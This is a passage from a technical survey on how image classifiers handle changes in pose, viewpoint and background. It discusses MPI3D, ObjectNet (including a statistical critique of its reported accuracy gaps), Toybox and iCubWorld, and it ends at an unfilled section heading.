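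Schott and colleagues also examined which unseen values harmed performance most. Camera height had a large effect, because moving the camera also moves everything else in the picture. When a value was outside the training range, the model tended to predict a value closer to the training average, while its estimates of the other factors stayed fairly accurate.

Newer work has done more to broaden these tests than to improve the comparison with photographs. In *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025) trained over 5,000 models on six datasets, including MPI3D. They varied how many factor values a test image could share with its nearest training example. Almost every model was perfect on familiar combinations, but none handled unseen values well. Between these extremes, accuracy usually rose with the number of shared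 values. Two experiments can therefore report very different drops in accuracy from missing combinations only because one leaves out more of them. *Disentangled Representation Learning via Flow Matching* (2026) tests a new method on MPI3D's toy renders but uses photographs of celebrities' faces as its real images, so it loses the advantage of MPI3D's matched renders and photographs.

### A robot finger and a cube

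*On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues, 2020) tested transfer in a second robot scene, where a three-jointed finger of the TriFinger robot pushes a cube around a bowl-shaped stage. The seven factors are the three joint angles and the cube's two position coordinates, rotation and colour. The team rendered one million images and took 1,809 labelled photographs from the same viewpoint. Unlike in MPI3D, the finger can hide the cube, and some combinations of factors are impossible because the finger and cube would overlap.

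They trained 1,080 autoencoders on the renders, then trained small predictors to read the factors from each autoencoder's code. They tested these predictors in increasingly unfamiliar conditions. When the autoencoder had seen the cube's colour but the predictor had not, more disentangled codes gave lower errors. This relationship weakened when the colour was also new to the autoencoder. On photographs, the relationship was "minor at best".

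This is compatible with the finding that rankings carry over, because Gondal and colleagues used renders to choose a method and then retrained it on photographs, while Dittadi and colleagues applied the render-trained models to photographs directly. A good score on renders can identify a promising method without showing which trained model will work on photographs. Adding random noise to the training images was more useful for getting a trained model to work on photographs. The noise imitated the effects of complex lighting in the photographs, and with it the predictors located the real cube to within 5% of its range along each axis, or about a centimetre.

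The TriFinger photographs don't help with viewpoint or background, since the camera never moves and neither factor varies.

### How far the results reach

MPI3D's objects are plain solids with no usual way up, so there is no canonical pose from which to measure a loss. The background can't act as a shortcut unless a researcher deliberately pairs colours with shapes in training. A later set, MPI3D-complex, has about 460,000 images of four real-world objects on the arm, according to *L-VAE* (2025). The comparisons above all used the plain solids, however. Gondal and colleagues shrank every image to 64 by 64 pixels, which removes much of the fine detail that distinguishes a photograph from a good render.

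Most of the models learned only from this scene. A classifier trained on millions of varied photographs might tolerate a change of renderer much better, or it might lose the benefit of its pretraining, as ResNet-50 did on the toy renders. To find out, a researcher could train a new final layer on such a classifier to name the six shapes from MPI3D photographs taken with one camera. Testing it on images from the other two cameras in all three versions, which have been public since 2019, would measure its sensitivity to viewpoint in photographs and in two qualities of render.

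## ObjectNet, household objects photographed in assigned poses and rooms

ObjectNet has much looser control than MPI3D, which varies plain solids exactly in a single cage, but it shows ordinary things, such as teapots, chairs and T-shirts, in thousands of homes. Like most of the rendered sweeps, it tests finished classifiers, so it is closer to a photographic version of those sweeps than the published experiments on iLab-20M or MPI3D are. Barbu and colleagues reported that classifiers scored 40 to 45 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet, and they attributed much of the loss to unusual rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds. The drop was real for classifiers of that period, but the analysis of its causes has a statistical flaw.

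### Assigning objects, poses and rooms

Barbu and colleagues recruited workers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw a list of ten kinds of object and chose one that was at hand, or asked for ten more. The software assigned the conditions at random:

- one of 50 object rotations, spread roughly evenly over a sphere
- one of 3 viewpoints: from above, from the side or at 45 degrees
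- one of 4 rooms: kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom

The worker's phone then showed a box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair. An animation turned the box from the object's usual pose to the assigned one. The worker took the object to the room, copied the pose and lined the object up with a drawing of the box on the camera screen. The instructions almost never included a picture of the object, because a picture might have steered workers towards a particular kind of chair or teapot.

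The three factors make 600 combinations, but ObjectNet has only about 160 photographs per category, so most combinations are missing from any one category. Researchers can therefore study only one or two factors at a time while the others vary at random.

The labels record the rotation the software requested, not the one the worker achieved, so workers' errors of around 20 degrees tend to make any real effect of rotation look smaller. Workers had no instructions for keeping an object in place, so some propped it up and others held it. One reviewer of the paper by Barbu and colleagues pointed out that this introduces another bias, because some rotations then come with a hand or an unnatural position. A second reviewer suggested using the phone's augmented-reality software to get more accurate poses.

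The 5,982 workers took 95,824 photographs, and the team kept 50,000 after checking each one by hand. About 23% of the originals showed a picture of the object on a screen. 20% came from central workplaces, where many workers would have used the same backgrounds. About 10% showed the wrong room or private information, and some photographs had more than one problem. The checkers were told to be permissive, so that they would not remove photographs just because the object was hard to recognize.

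Removing so many photographs weakens the random assignment. If workers failed more often at awkward poses, for example, the remaining photographs would show too many easy poses. Barbu and colleagues acknowledge that the rejections can skew the distribution and that the true rotations are less uniform than the requested ones.

### The drop in accuracy

The researchers tested six classifiers, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), on the 113 of ObjectNet's 313 categories that are also in ImageNet. The classifiers were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet's photographs than on ImageNet's photographs of the same categories. Newer classifiers did better on both sets, but the gap did not close. ResNet-152 got 29% of the ObjectNet photographs right.

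In a pilot study, seven people scored around 95%. But they had to say which objects were present in a scene, whereas a classifier has to name the one object the worker meant to photograph.

To find out whether the loss came only from an unfamiliar style of photograph, the team made a one-time exception to its own ban on training. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of ObjectNet and tested it on the rest:

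| Training photographs per category | Accuracy, 113 shared categories | Accuracy, all 313 categories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | – |
| 8 | 39% | 23% |
| 16 | 45% | 28% |
| 64 | 50% | 31% |

Barbu and colleagues considered these gains small. In an earlier survey of 11 other datasets, eight images per category had raised accuracy by about 37 points, compared with 10 points on ObjectNet. They concluded that ObjectNet is difficult because its rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds vary, not because of the particular look of its images.

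The comparison is not quite fair, because the gains on the other datasets seem to start from classifiers trained on one image per category. ResNet-152 had already learned the shared categories from more than a thousand ImageNet photographs each, so it had less to gain. With 64 photographs per category, it recovered 21 points, about half of the original loss. Retraining only the last layer also can't give a network features that it lacks. The experiment shows that ResNet-152's features do not separate these objects well, but it doesn't show whether rotation, clutter or something else is the reason.

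### Gaps that ranking can produce by chance

Barbu and colleagues also compared ResNet-152's accuracy across the conditions of each factor. They reported that accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint.

For each category, they calculated the accuracy in each condition and ranked the conditions from best to worst. The best room might be the kitchen for teapots and the bedroom for pillows. They then averaged the accuracies for the best conditions across categories, then for the second-best, and so on. They expected these averages to be roughly equal if the classifier were robust to a factor.

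This expectation is wrong. Suppose that the room makes no difference at all and that the classifier always has a 29% chance of being right. With 160 photographs in a category, each room has about 40, and the standard error of its measured accuracy is:

√(0.29 × 0.71 ÷ 40) = 0.072, or about 7 points

The four measured accuracies will therefore differ by chance. Ranking the rooms within each category puts the luckiest first and the unluckiest last every time, so averaging over 113 categories does not cancel out the chance differences. Under the normal approximation, the expected gap between the highest and lowest accuracies is 2.06 standard errors for four equal conditions and 1.69 for three.

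| If the factor has no effect | Four rooms | Three viewpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs per condition in each category | 40 | 53 |
| Standard error | 7.2 points | 6.2 points |
| Average accuracy in the highest-ranked condition | 36% | 34% |
| Average accuracy in the lowest-ranked condition | 22% | 24% |
| Expected gap | 15 points | 10 points |
| Gap that Barbu and colleagues reported | 15 points | 15 points |

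The whole background gap could thus come from chance, and so could a large part of the viewpoint gap.

Differences in accuracy between categories lower the expected gaps somewhat. ResNet-152 scored 60% to 80% on plungers, safety pins and drills, but under 5% on French presses, pitchers and plates. Accuracy close to zero can't vary much, so at 5% the expected gap between rooms is only about 7 points. If a third of the categories were at 5%, a third at 29% and a third at 53%, the average expected gap would be about 13 points for rooms and 9 for viewpoints. Uneven numbers of photographs raise the gaps slightly, because accuracy is noisier in categories with few photographs.

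The real effect is not simply the reported gap minus the chance gap. If the real differences between conditions are also roughly normal, the two combine as squares:

real gap ≈ √(reported gap² − chance gap²)

For viewpoint, a reported gap of 15 points and a chance gap of 9 or 10 imply a real gap of about 11 or 12. For background, a chance gap of 15 implies almost no real effect, while a chance gap of 13 implies one of about 7 points. A small change in the assumptions therefore greatly changes the background estimate. The reported gaps are also rounded, so even the viewpoint estimate is rough. It suggests that viewpoint matters within categories, though the best viewpoint may differ from one category to the next.

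The gap to expect by chance can't be calculated the same way for rotation, because the sizes of the groups are unknown. Dividing 160 photographs among 50 rotations leaves about three for each, so the measured accuracy for one rotation could usually be only 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Luck alone would put the best and worst of 50 such results far more than 20 points apart, so the reported 20-point gap must come from some other grouping or summary. Barbu and colleagues add that some categories lack certain rotations, which leaves few images in the later bins.

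The three gaps also can't show which factor matters most, because a factor with more conditions tends to have a larger gap by chance, and rotation has by far the most conditions. Rotation's gap is the largest, which would match the rendered finding that pose matters more than background, but it could be due to the number of conditions.

### Choosing the best conditions afterwards

When Barbu and colleagues kept only the better-performing rotations, viewpoints and backgrounds, accuracy mostly returned to its ImageNet level, which they took as further support for their explanation. One reviewer of the paper found this result crucial because it seemed to rule out other main causes of the drop, such as lighting.

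Choosing conditions by their results has the same flaw as ranking them. Four rooms and three viewpoints make 12 combinations, with about 13 photographs of each category in each. The standard error is then about 12 points, and the highest-scoring of 12 equally difficult combinations will on average score 1.63 standard errors above its true accuracy. Picking it would raise the measured accuracy from 29% to about 49%, even if neither room nor viewpoint had any effect. Choosing among rotations too would raise it further. Accuracy could therefore rise most of the way to its ImageNet level even if lighting, clutter or the choice of objects had caused the drop.

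A simple remedy is to split each category's photographs at random into two halves, rank the rooms on one half, and measure the gap between the top- and bottom-ranked rooms on the other. Luck in the first half doesn't carry over to the second, so the expected gap is zero if the room has no effect. Averaged over 113 categories, the gap would have a 95% margin of error of about 3 points, which swapping the halves and averaging the two results would narrow a little. The method would understate the difference between the truly best and worst rooms, because 20 photographs per room will often produce the wrong ranking.

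Researchers could also decide on the comparison before looking at any results. The shared categories have about 4,600 photographs per room, so overall accuracy in kitchens and bedrooms could be compared to within about 2 points. That comparison would miss effects that cancel, such as higher accuracy on teapots in kitchens and on pillows in bedrooms. To check whether a model uses the room as a shortcut, a researcher could name each object's usual room in advance and compare accuracy there with accuracy in the other three. Neither comparison requires new photographs, because every image comes with its assigned room, viewpoint and rotation.

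### Cropping to the object

Ali Borji, who had led the work on iLab-20M, raised a different objection in *ObjectNet Dataset* (Borji, 2020). Borji argued that the original test used whole scenes, while the classifiers had been trained mostly on pictures of single objects. If a mug stands next to a laptop, a classifier that outputs "laptop" is marked wrong, even though a laptop is in the scene. Allowing five guesses helps only partly, because the scene may contain five other objects.

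Six networks were tested on all 18,574 ObjectNet photographs in the categories shared with ImageNet, with each photograph cropped to a box drawn around the target object. Accuracy was 20 to 30 points higher than on the full photographs. For bananas, it rose from 26.88% to 70.3%.

In *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* (2021), the longer version of his analysis, Borji reported a smaller gain of 10 to 15 points over the scores in the original paper. His own scores on full photographs were lower than the published ones, possibly because he did not use altered copies of each test image to improve the predictions. Cropping might therefore add more than 10 to 15 points to the original results, but this depends on code he did not have. He estimated that even with an extra 30 points, a gap of at least 15 would remain between ObjectNet and ImageNet.

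Cropping removes the other objects, but it also removes the room and makes the target larger in the picture. In the rendered sweeps, shrinking an object can lower accuracy by many points, so some of Borji's gain may have come from enlarging the target. To isolate the effect of clutter, a researcher would have to blank out the surroundings and leave the object at its original size.

Borji also checked whether cropping helps when the training and test images have the same form. He trained three copies of ResNet-18 on ten categories from COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes. The copy trained and tested on whole scenes scored 66.9%, the one on cropped objects scored 78%, and the one on objects cut out along their outlines scored 80.3%. Unfamiliarity with cluttered scenes therefore can't be the only reason cropping helps. With only 300 test images, the small difference between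 the last two scores could be chance.

While drawing the boxes, he found other problems unrelated to assigned pose. Some labels were wrong, some objects were dimly lit or partly hidden by hands, and a few were recognizable only from the writing on them. Several categories were easy to confuse, such as bath towels and bed sheets. All of these problems lower a classifier's score, and none appears in a rendered sweep that shows one clearly lit object.

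Object detectors, which find and label each object in a picture, might be expected to cope better with busy scenes. Borji (2022), in *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection*, tested two of them on 5,875 ObjectNet photographs from 29 categories. The detectors had learned from COCO. Their average precision, a score from 0 to 100 that combines finding objects with labelling them correctly, was much lower on ObjectNet:

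| Detector | COCO | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet | 51.2 | 23.9 |
| DetectoRS | 49.1 | 20.3 |

This suggests that clutter doesn't fully explain the fall, but the size of the fall is uncertain. Borji marked only one object per photograph, so a detector that correctly found a second chair elsewhere in the room would probably lose points for it. The two scores also cover different sets of categories.

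### How long people need to look

ObjectNet's photographs might simply be harder to recognize, for people as well as machines. Mayo, Cummings and colleagues, including Barbu, tested this with 50 of the shared categories in *How hard are computer vision datasets?* (2023). They cropped 2,500 photographs from each dataset to the target object. They showed each one for between 17 milliseconds and 10 seconds, followed by a pattern that stopped people from processing the image further. Each person then picked one of 50 category names. After removing faulty images, the researchers had 200,382 answers about 4,771 photographs.

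People were almost equally accurate on the two datasets. In a laboratory version with 200 of the photographs, they were nearly 100% correct when they had 10 seconds to look. The cropped ObjectNet photographs therefore contain enough information to identify the objects, and the machines' extra difficulty comes from how they learned to recognize objects rather than from unusually poor images.

Unusual poses may still make objects harder for people to recognize, because other difficulties in ImageNet's photographs might offset the effect of pose. In the rendered test by Ollikka and colleagues, people who had only a brief look did worse on turned objects. ObjectNet's poses may be milder on average than the rendered ones, because they include ordinary poses and nobody selected them for fooling a network. On the turned renders that were not selected that way, people with unlimited time were nearly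 100% accurate, compared with 82% for the best conventional vision network. In both the photographs and the renders, people can recognize objects that classifiers miss.

Mayo and colleagues also tested dozens of models. The performance gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet was wider on photographs that people needed longer to recognize. In most families of models, larger versions narrowed the gap on the easy photographs but hardly at all on the hard ones; the CLIP family was the exception. Slightly under 90% of the photographs in both datasets were easy for people, so a model can score well overall and still do poorly on the rest.

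The hard photographs tended to show atypical or partly hidden objects, or difficult lighting. However, the researchers found no correlation between viewing time and existing labels for pose, lighting and 14 other properties of the ImageNet photographs, so pose alone doesn't explain which photographs people find hard.

### Models from 2025

The gap is much smaller for recent models. *DINOv3* (2025) reports the closest modern equivalent of the 2019 test. The researchers kept each network fixed, trained a new final layer on ImageNet and tested the result on both datasets. The DINO models and Franca had learned from images alone, and the others in this selection from images with text:

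| Model | ImageNet | ObjectNet | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception Encoder | 89.3% | 80.2% | 9.1 |
| DINOv3 | 88.4% | 79.0% | 9.4 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1% | 78.6% | 10.5 |
| EVA-CLIP | 87.9% | 71.9% | 16.0 |
| AIMv2 | 87.9% | 69.0% | 18.9 |
| DINOv2 | 87.3% | 66.4% | 20.9 |
| Franca | 84.8% | 54.5% | 30.3 |

The ImageNet column covers all 1,000 categories, so these gaps are not exactly comparable with the original 40 to 45 points. But Barbu and colleagues found the shared categories only slightly harder than average, so this probably makes little difference.

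Perception Encoder and DINOv2 are 2 points apart on ImageNet but almost 14 points apart on ObjectNet. In 2019, by contrast, better classifiers had improved on both datasets, while the gap between their ImageNet and ObjectNet scores stayed about the same. DINOv3's result shows that a model can do well on ObjectNet without training on text.

*Perception Encoder* (2025) reports a different test, in which the model matches each photograph to a category name without extra training. It scored 88.2% on the shared ObjectNet categories and 85.4% on ImageNet. The lack of a gap may be misleading, because ImageNet has many more categories, including dog breeds that are easy to mix up. *DINOv3* tested the same network with a final layer trained on ImageNet, and it scored 8 points lower on ObjectNet than in the first test. That layer may have picked up a bias toward usual views from ImageNet, or the task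 may have been harder because it had 1,000 possible answers.

The models also scored higher on the 113 shared categories than on all 313. On the full set, Perception Encoder scored 79.0% and SigLIP 2 scored 78.1%, each about 10 points lower than on the shared categories. InternVL-C, an older model, trailed Perception Encoder by 7.6 points on the shared categories and 11.8 on the full set.

Videos might help a model learn how objects look from different angles. *Perception Encoder* trained its model further on 22 million captioned videos, and accuracy rose from 87.1% to 88.2% on ObjectNet and from 85.2% to 85.4% on ImageNet. However, the videos came with new, more detailed captions, which may have caused the gain.

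Such a model's overall score limits how much accuracy it can lose to ObjectNet's mixture of conditions. At a score of 88.2%, the average loss is at most 11.8 points, even if the model would be perfect on the same objects in ordinary views. Individual rotations could lower accuracy far more. Neither paper divides its ObjectNet score by rotation, viewpoint or room, so we can't tell whether the remaining errors are mainly in unusual poses.

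A model could also score high partly because its training data included the test photographs, which have been public since 2019. Barbu and colleagues put a one-pixel red border around every image so that others could search for copies in training data.

### Comparing the drop with the rendered losses

In Abbas and Deny's rendered sweep, turning objects cost conventional networks 29.5 points on average. ObjectNet's drop of 40 to 45 points may look like a photographic confirmation with an even larger effect, but the two figures measure different things:

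| | Abbas and Deny's renders | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| Reference condition | The same objects, upright | Other objects, in ImageNet photographs |
| Objects included | Only those that a classifier recognized when upright | All, whether or not a classifier would recognize them upright |
| Rotations | One axis at a time, without ordinary views | 50 rotations around a sphere, including ordinary ones, as far as workers could achieve them |
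| Background | The same for upright and turned objects | A different room or home |
| Size in the picture | Fixed | Varies |

A rough calculation suggests that the two results are compatible. Turning the rendered objects cut accuracy by about a third, from a starting point of over 90%. ResNet-152 scored roughly 70% on ImageNet's photographs of the shared categories, and a cut of one third would lower that to about 47%. Other differences would then have to account for the remaining 18 points down to 29%, and Borji's gain from cropping was about that large. However, a smaller effect of rotation combined with larger effects of clutter, object size and atypical objects would fit the photographs equally well.

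The results for single categories are another reason not to explain everything by pose. In 3DB's renders, accuracy on a drill varied widely with its orientation. Yet drills were among ResNet-152's best categories on ObjectNet, at 60% to 80% accuracy, even though workers photographed them in random rotations. Plates look the same when rotated about their central axis, but the classifier got fewer than 5% of them right. It may have confused plates with other tableware, or with objects on or around them.

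ObjectNet results agree most closely with the rendered sweeps on the effect of training. Conventional ImageNet classifiers lost 40 to 45 points, while the best models of 2025, trained on far more images, lost about 10 in a similar test. The smaller drop is consistent with the rendered finding that larger training sets usually reduce sensitivity to pose. But it doesn't show that sensitivity to pose specifically fell, because the newer models may have improved mainly on clutter or unusual objects.

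To measure how much accuracy is lost from rotation alone, researchers need photographs of the same object, such as a teapot, upright and overturned in the same place. ObjectNet wasn't designed to provide such pairs, because its workers received a new random assignment for each photograph. Videos of objects turned by hand do provide them.

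## Toybox and iCubWorld, objects turned by hand in front of a camera

Toybox has videos of 360 objects, each turned by hand in front of an off-white wall. There are 30 objects in each of 12 categories: balls, cups, mugs, spoons, cats, ducks, giraffes, horses, planes, cars, helicopters and trucks. The person filming wore a camera built into a pair of glasses. Wang and colleagues recorded 12 clips of each object:

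| Clips | Movement | Length of each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Two somersaults towards the viewer, or two away (pitch) | 20 seconds |
| 2 | Two turns in the plane of the picture, clockwise or anticlockwise (roll) | 20 seconds |
| 2 | Two turns about the vertical axis, to the right or left (yaw) | 20 seconds |
| 3 | Three shifts back and forth: sideways, up and down, or nearer and farther | 20 seconds |
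| 1 | Free play, mostly turning | 20 seconds |
| 2 | The object held still in its canonical pose, or the background alone | 2 seconds |

Every turn starts from the canonical pose, which for a mug is upright with the handle to the right. Objects are turned about one axis at a time against a plain wall, which closely resembles Abbas and Deny's renders on grey. Somersaults and turns in the picture plane both put the object upside down, and somersaults also show its underside, which a camera circling an upright object never captures. Because the wall is plain, Toybox can't be used to test the effect of backgrounds.

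### Estimating the angle from the time

Recorded instructions helped the people filming keep a steady speed, so the angle in any frame is approximately:

angle = 720° × time since the turning began ÷ time taken for both turns

For the second turn, the angle is the formula's result minus 360°. The video has 30 frames a second, so the object turns about 1.2° between frames, but the estimated angle is much less precise than that. If someone takes six seconds over the first half-turn instead of five, the object has turned 150° after five seconds, while the formula gives 180°.

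A steady delay is easier to correct, because each turn also has a clip in the opposite direction. A dip in accuracy would appear too late in both clips. With both positions measured as clockwise angles, the delay would shift one forward and the other back by the same amount, so averaging them would cancel it.

Steady turning should cause little blur, but jerky movement or a long exposure in dim light could cause more. Objects also sometimes left the picture. In *An Object is Worth Six Thousand Pictures* (2017), Wang, Eliott and colleagues report finding about 10,000 nearly empty frames, or 1% of the total, in an earlier, half-finished version of the collection. Anyone measuring accuracy by angle should remove such frames, because errors on them would look like failures to recognize the object in a particular pose.

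### More objects or more views

Wang and colleagues' first experiments tested what kind of variety is most useful in training. They took Inception-v3, already trained on ImageNet, retrained its last layer on Toybox frames and tested it on 1,200 ImageNet photographs of the same 12 categories. The table combines their results with one from Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *An Object Is More Than a Single Image*, who report the error for 100 images per object:

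| Objects per category | Images per object | Images per category | Error on ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 60.63% |
| 2 | 550 | 1,100 | 51.98% |
| 30 | about 37 | 1,100 | 21.43% |
| 12 | 1 | 12 | 33.0% |
| 12 | 10 | 120 | 27.5% |
| 12 | 40 | 480 | 24.8% |
| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 23.9% |

One picture of each of 12 objects was far more useful than 1,100 pictures of a single object. Adding views also helped, though mostly at the start. The training sets with more views also had more images, so the gain of 9 points isn't due to variety of view alone. ImageNet mostly shows objects in their usual poses, so unusual views had little chance to improve the test results, and the experiment doesn't measure how well the network recognizes objects from unusual angles, such as a mug from below.

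### A turning mug inside the network

Wang and colleagues also recorded the 2,048 neurons in the network's last hidden layer while a mug turned about its vertical axis. Some neurons were always active and some never were. Others were active only when the handle stuck out to one side, or only when it was in front of or behind the mug. To find the neurons that responded to the handle's position, they looked for activity that rose and fell twice per turn.

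They then silenced neurons by setting them to zero, starting with those that fluctuated most. The network's score for "mug" on ImageNet photographs of mugs fell faster than when they silenced neurons at random, but the effect on its score for "car" was no greater than with random silencing. Silencing the top 20 or so slightly raised the probability of "cup", which suggests that some of them detect handles. A neuron can therefore change with viewpoint and still help recognition, although the change would lower its invariance score on Madan and colleagues' measure.

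In the 2017 paper, as one mug turned, the network's score for "mug" dipped and its score for "cup" rose whenever the handle was in front or behind. The scores stayed fairly constant for a cup, which looks the same from every side. This agrees with the rendered finding that orientation matters less for symmetrical objects, though it comes from only one mug and one cup. The dip when the handle points at the camera is better evidence of a weakness in the network than the dip when the handle is behind the mug, because a picture with the handle hidden is ambiguous.

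### Learning from several views of one object

Sanyal, Michelson and colleagues (2023), in *A Computational Account Of Self-Supervised Visual Learning From Egocentric Object Play*, trained a ResNet-18 from scratch without category labels. They used SimCLR, a method that teaches a network to produce similar outputs for two paired images and different outputs for all others. For an image *a* paired with *b*, the loss is:

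loss = −log [ exp(s(a, b) ÷ τ) ÷ Σ exp(s(a, k) ÷ τ) ]

Here *s* is the similarity between two outputs, the sum covers every other image *k* in the batch, and τ controls how sharply the loss responds to differences in similarity. SimCLR normally pairs two altered copies of one picture, for example with different crops and colours. Sanyal and colleagues also paired different views, then froze the network and trained a final layer with labels. They used 27 objects per category for training and three for testing.

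| Images paired in training | Accuracy on new Toybox objects |
|---|---|
| Two copies of the same frame | 46.54% |
| Two frames from the same clip | 73.83% |
| Two frames of the same object, from any of its clips | 71.92% |
| Two frames of any objects in the same category | 69.13% |
| No pairs (ordinary training with labels) | 73.57% |

Pairing views of the same object raised accuracy by over 25 points and did about as well as ordinary training with labels. The smaller differences mean little, because there were only 36 test objects and two training runs. In one experiment, small turns were enough to improve accuracy, which was 74.05% when the paired frames were 0.67 seconds apart and 48.94% when they were copies of the same frame. The paper equates 0.67 seconds with a 12° turn, but an object that makes two full turns in 20 seconds rotates 24° in that time.

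The gain carried over to other photographs. Accuracy at telling apart the objects in ALOI, the older turntable collection, rose from 79.91% to 95.07%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs of the Toybox categories rose from 49.49% to 60.37%. Better recognition of hands can't easily explain the improvement on turntable pictures. But all these scores are averages, so they don't show whether the network became less sensitive to pose or better at every pose.

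Aubret, Ernst and colleagues (2022), in *Time to augment self-supervised visual representation learning*, ran similar experiments on both renders and photographs. They rendered toys in a furnished house and, separately, as plain grey shapes on a blank background. For photographs they used Toybox and CORe50, a set of videos of 50 hand-held objects in 11 settings. These are the accuracies with SimCLR:

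| Pairs used in training | Rendered house | Rendered grey shapes | Toybox | CORe50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies of one image | 32.8% | 52.7% | 31.3% | 54.4% |
| Successive views, unaltered | 36.9% | 59.8% | 18.9% | 44.9% |
| Successive views, altered | 53.7% | 62.1% | 37.8% | 61.0% |

Combining views with alterations helped in all four settings, and also with two other learning methods. Using views alone helped on the renders but hurt on the photographs, although the CORe50 results varied too much between runs to be sure of the loss there. For Toybox, relying on the renders alone would have given the wrong direction for this effect.

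Aubret and colleagues suggest that a network doesn't learn to ignore colour from views alone. Successive Toybox frames also share the same wall, light and hand, so a network can match them without learning much about the object. The grey shapes had no colour to match, the room in the rendered house kept changing, and neither set of renders included hands. The networks differed too, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

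### iCubWorld Transformations

In *Are we done with object recognition?* (2017), Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues filmed through the eyes of iCub, a humanoid robot. A person held up 200 household objects from 20 categories, and the robot tracked each object and kept the camera on it. The videos separate four kinds of change, and a fifth video mixes them:

| Video | What changes | What stays roughly the same |
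|---|---|---|
| 2D rotation | Turn in the plane of the picture | Visible side, size, position |
| 3D rotation | Sides of the object in view | Size, position |
| Scale | Distance from the robot | Orientation |
| Background | Part of the room behind the object | Size, pose |
| Mix | All of these | Nothing in particular |

Each video lasts 20 seconds, except the mix, which lasts 40, and the team filmed every object on two days. The rotations have no angle labels, and the rotations in depth follow no fixed axis, so iCubWorld is less suited than Toybox to measuring accuracy by angle.

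The researchers first tested four networks already trained on ImageNet, including GoogLeNet and ResNet-50, on the 11 categories that appear in both collections. Accuracy was roughly 50% to 60% lower than on ImageNet photographs, even though the networks had to choose among only 11 labels. This drop combines the effects of pose, distance, hands, the robot's camera and the choice of objects. Training a new classifier on the networks' features raised accuracy to about 70% to 90%, so the features contained much of the necessary information.

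In frame-by-frame results for mugs and soap dispensers, GoogLeNet's errors in the 2D rotation videos came at regular intervals, when the object had turned away from upright. In the scale videos, most errors came when the object was far away. Both patterns agree in direction with the rendered sweeps, but they cover only two categories, and Pasquale and colleagues present them as qualitative evidence, without a measured loss for each angle or distance.

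A second experiment restricted the training data. The researchers trained classifiers for 15 categories on features from the ImageNet networks, using one kind of video at a time, and tested them on new objects in all five kinds:

- **In-plane rotation:** training on it did not prepare a classifier well for rotation in depth, which is unsurprising because it never shows the object's other sides.
- **Scale and background:** classifiers trained on either of these, or on in-plane rotation, also did poorly on the other two. This surprised the researchers, who thought the networks could have learned to handle such simple changes from ImageNet.
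- **Mix:** training on the mixed video gave fairly good accuracy on every kind of change.

Using all the frames instead of about 20 per video hardly helped, even when the training and test videos showed the same kind of change. But with 900 training images per category, going from one object to seven raised accuracy by over 20 points, much as in Toybox.

Views mattered more when the task was to tell 50 individual objects apart, where more images of each object raised accuracy by 15 to 20 points. Fine-tuning a network on videos of objects from five other categories also helped. With 10 images per object, the fine-tuned network did about as well as the original had with 150. The same fine-tuning did not improve category recognition, which fits Alcorn and colleagues' finding that training on strange poses of some objects did little for others. But the gain on individual objects shows that whether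 such training helps with other objects depends on the task.

### The hand as an obstacle and a cue

The hand holding an object can make a classifier seem more sensitive to rotation than it is. People often have to shift their grip during a full turn, so the covered part of the object changes with the angle. If their fingers cover a mug's handle only when the mug is upside down, accuracy would fall at 180° even if the classifier could recognize an uncovered upside-down mug perfectly. Rendered sweeps avoid this problem because nothing is in front of the object.

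People hold a spoon differently from a ball and need two hands for some of the larger objects, so a network trained on Toybox could also use the grip as a shortcut for recognizing the object. The network in Wang and colleagues' experiments can't have relied on grips alone, because it also recognized ImageNet photographs without hands. One check is to blank out the object and leave the hand. If a classifier still names the category more often than chance, the hand or the outline of the blanked area reveals the category.

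A researcher could copy the hand's outline from an upside-down frame onto an upright one to measure how much accuracy falls because the hand hides part of the object. Rendering the object with a similar hand would make the comparison with a rendered sweep even fairer.

### Accuracy by angle for one category

Here is how to measure a finished classifier's sensitivity to in-plane rotation, using Toybox's mugs:

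1. Take the clockwise and anticlockwise clips of all 30 mugs. Mark when the turning starts and ends, and estimate the angle in each frame.
2. Convert the anticlockwise angles to clockwise ones by subtracting them from 360°.
3. Sort the frames into 12 groups, each 30° wide and centred on 0°, 30°, 60° and so on. Every mug contributes about 25 frames to each group per turn, or 100 over four turns.
4. Record the share of correct answers for each mug in each group, then average over the mugs.
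5. Subtract the accuracy at 180° from the accuracy at 0° to get the loss from turning the mug upside down.

Each group has about 3,000 frames, but they show only 30 mugs, so the margin of error should be based on differences between mugs. If the loss varies between mugs with a standard deviation of 40 points, the 95% margin for the average is about 15 points. That is small enough to detect a large loss but not to tell a 20-point loss from a 30-point one. Errors in the estimated angles would also move some frames into neighbouring groups and make a narrow dip look shallower.

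The researcher can use the two-second clip of each mug held still to select mugs that the classifier recognizes when upright, as in the rendered sweeps, without using the test frames. The researcher should decide beforehand whether "cup" counts as correct. Repeating the procedure with balls and spoons would test whether orientation matters less for round objects, and the somersault clips would show whether the classifier does worse at 90° than at 180°.

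The mug and cup recordings and GoogLeNet's frame-by-frame errors come closest to such a test, but both involve networks designed in 2015 or earlier. *How Infant-Like, Embodied Visual Experiences Can Support Generalization to In-The-Wild Images* (Sanyal, Michelson and Kunda, 2025), a more recent paper from the Toybox laboratory, instead studies how a network that has seen many views of a few objects can learn to recognize ordinary photographs of many objects. It reports that two standard methods for adapting a network to new kinds of images did poorly on this problem, and that a new training objective did better.

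## CO3D and MVImgNet, videos filmed while walking around an object

CO3D and MVImgNet together contain well over 200,000 videos filmed by walking around an object with a phone, with an estimated camera position for nearly every frame. This method works for objects that are hard to turn over in front of a camera, such as sofas, and no hand hides part of the object, as one always does in Toybox. The videos show the most ordinary kind of viewpoint change, in which someone sees the side or back of an upright object.

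### The two collections

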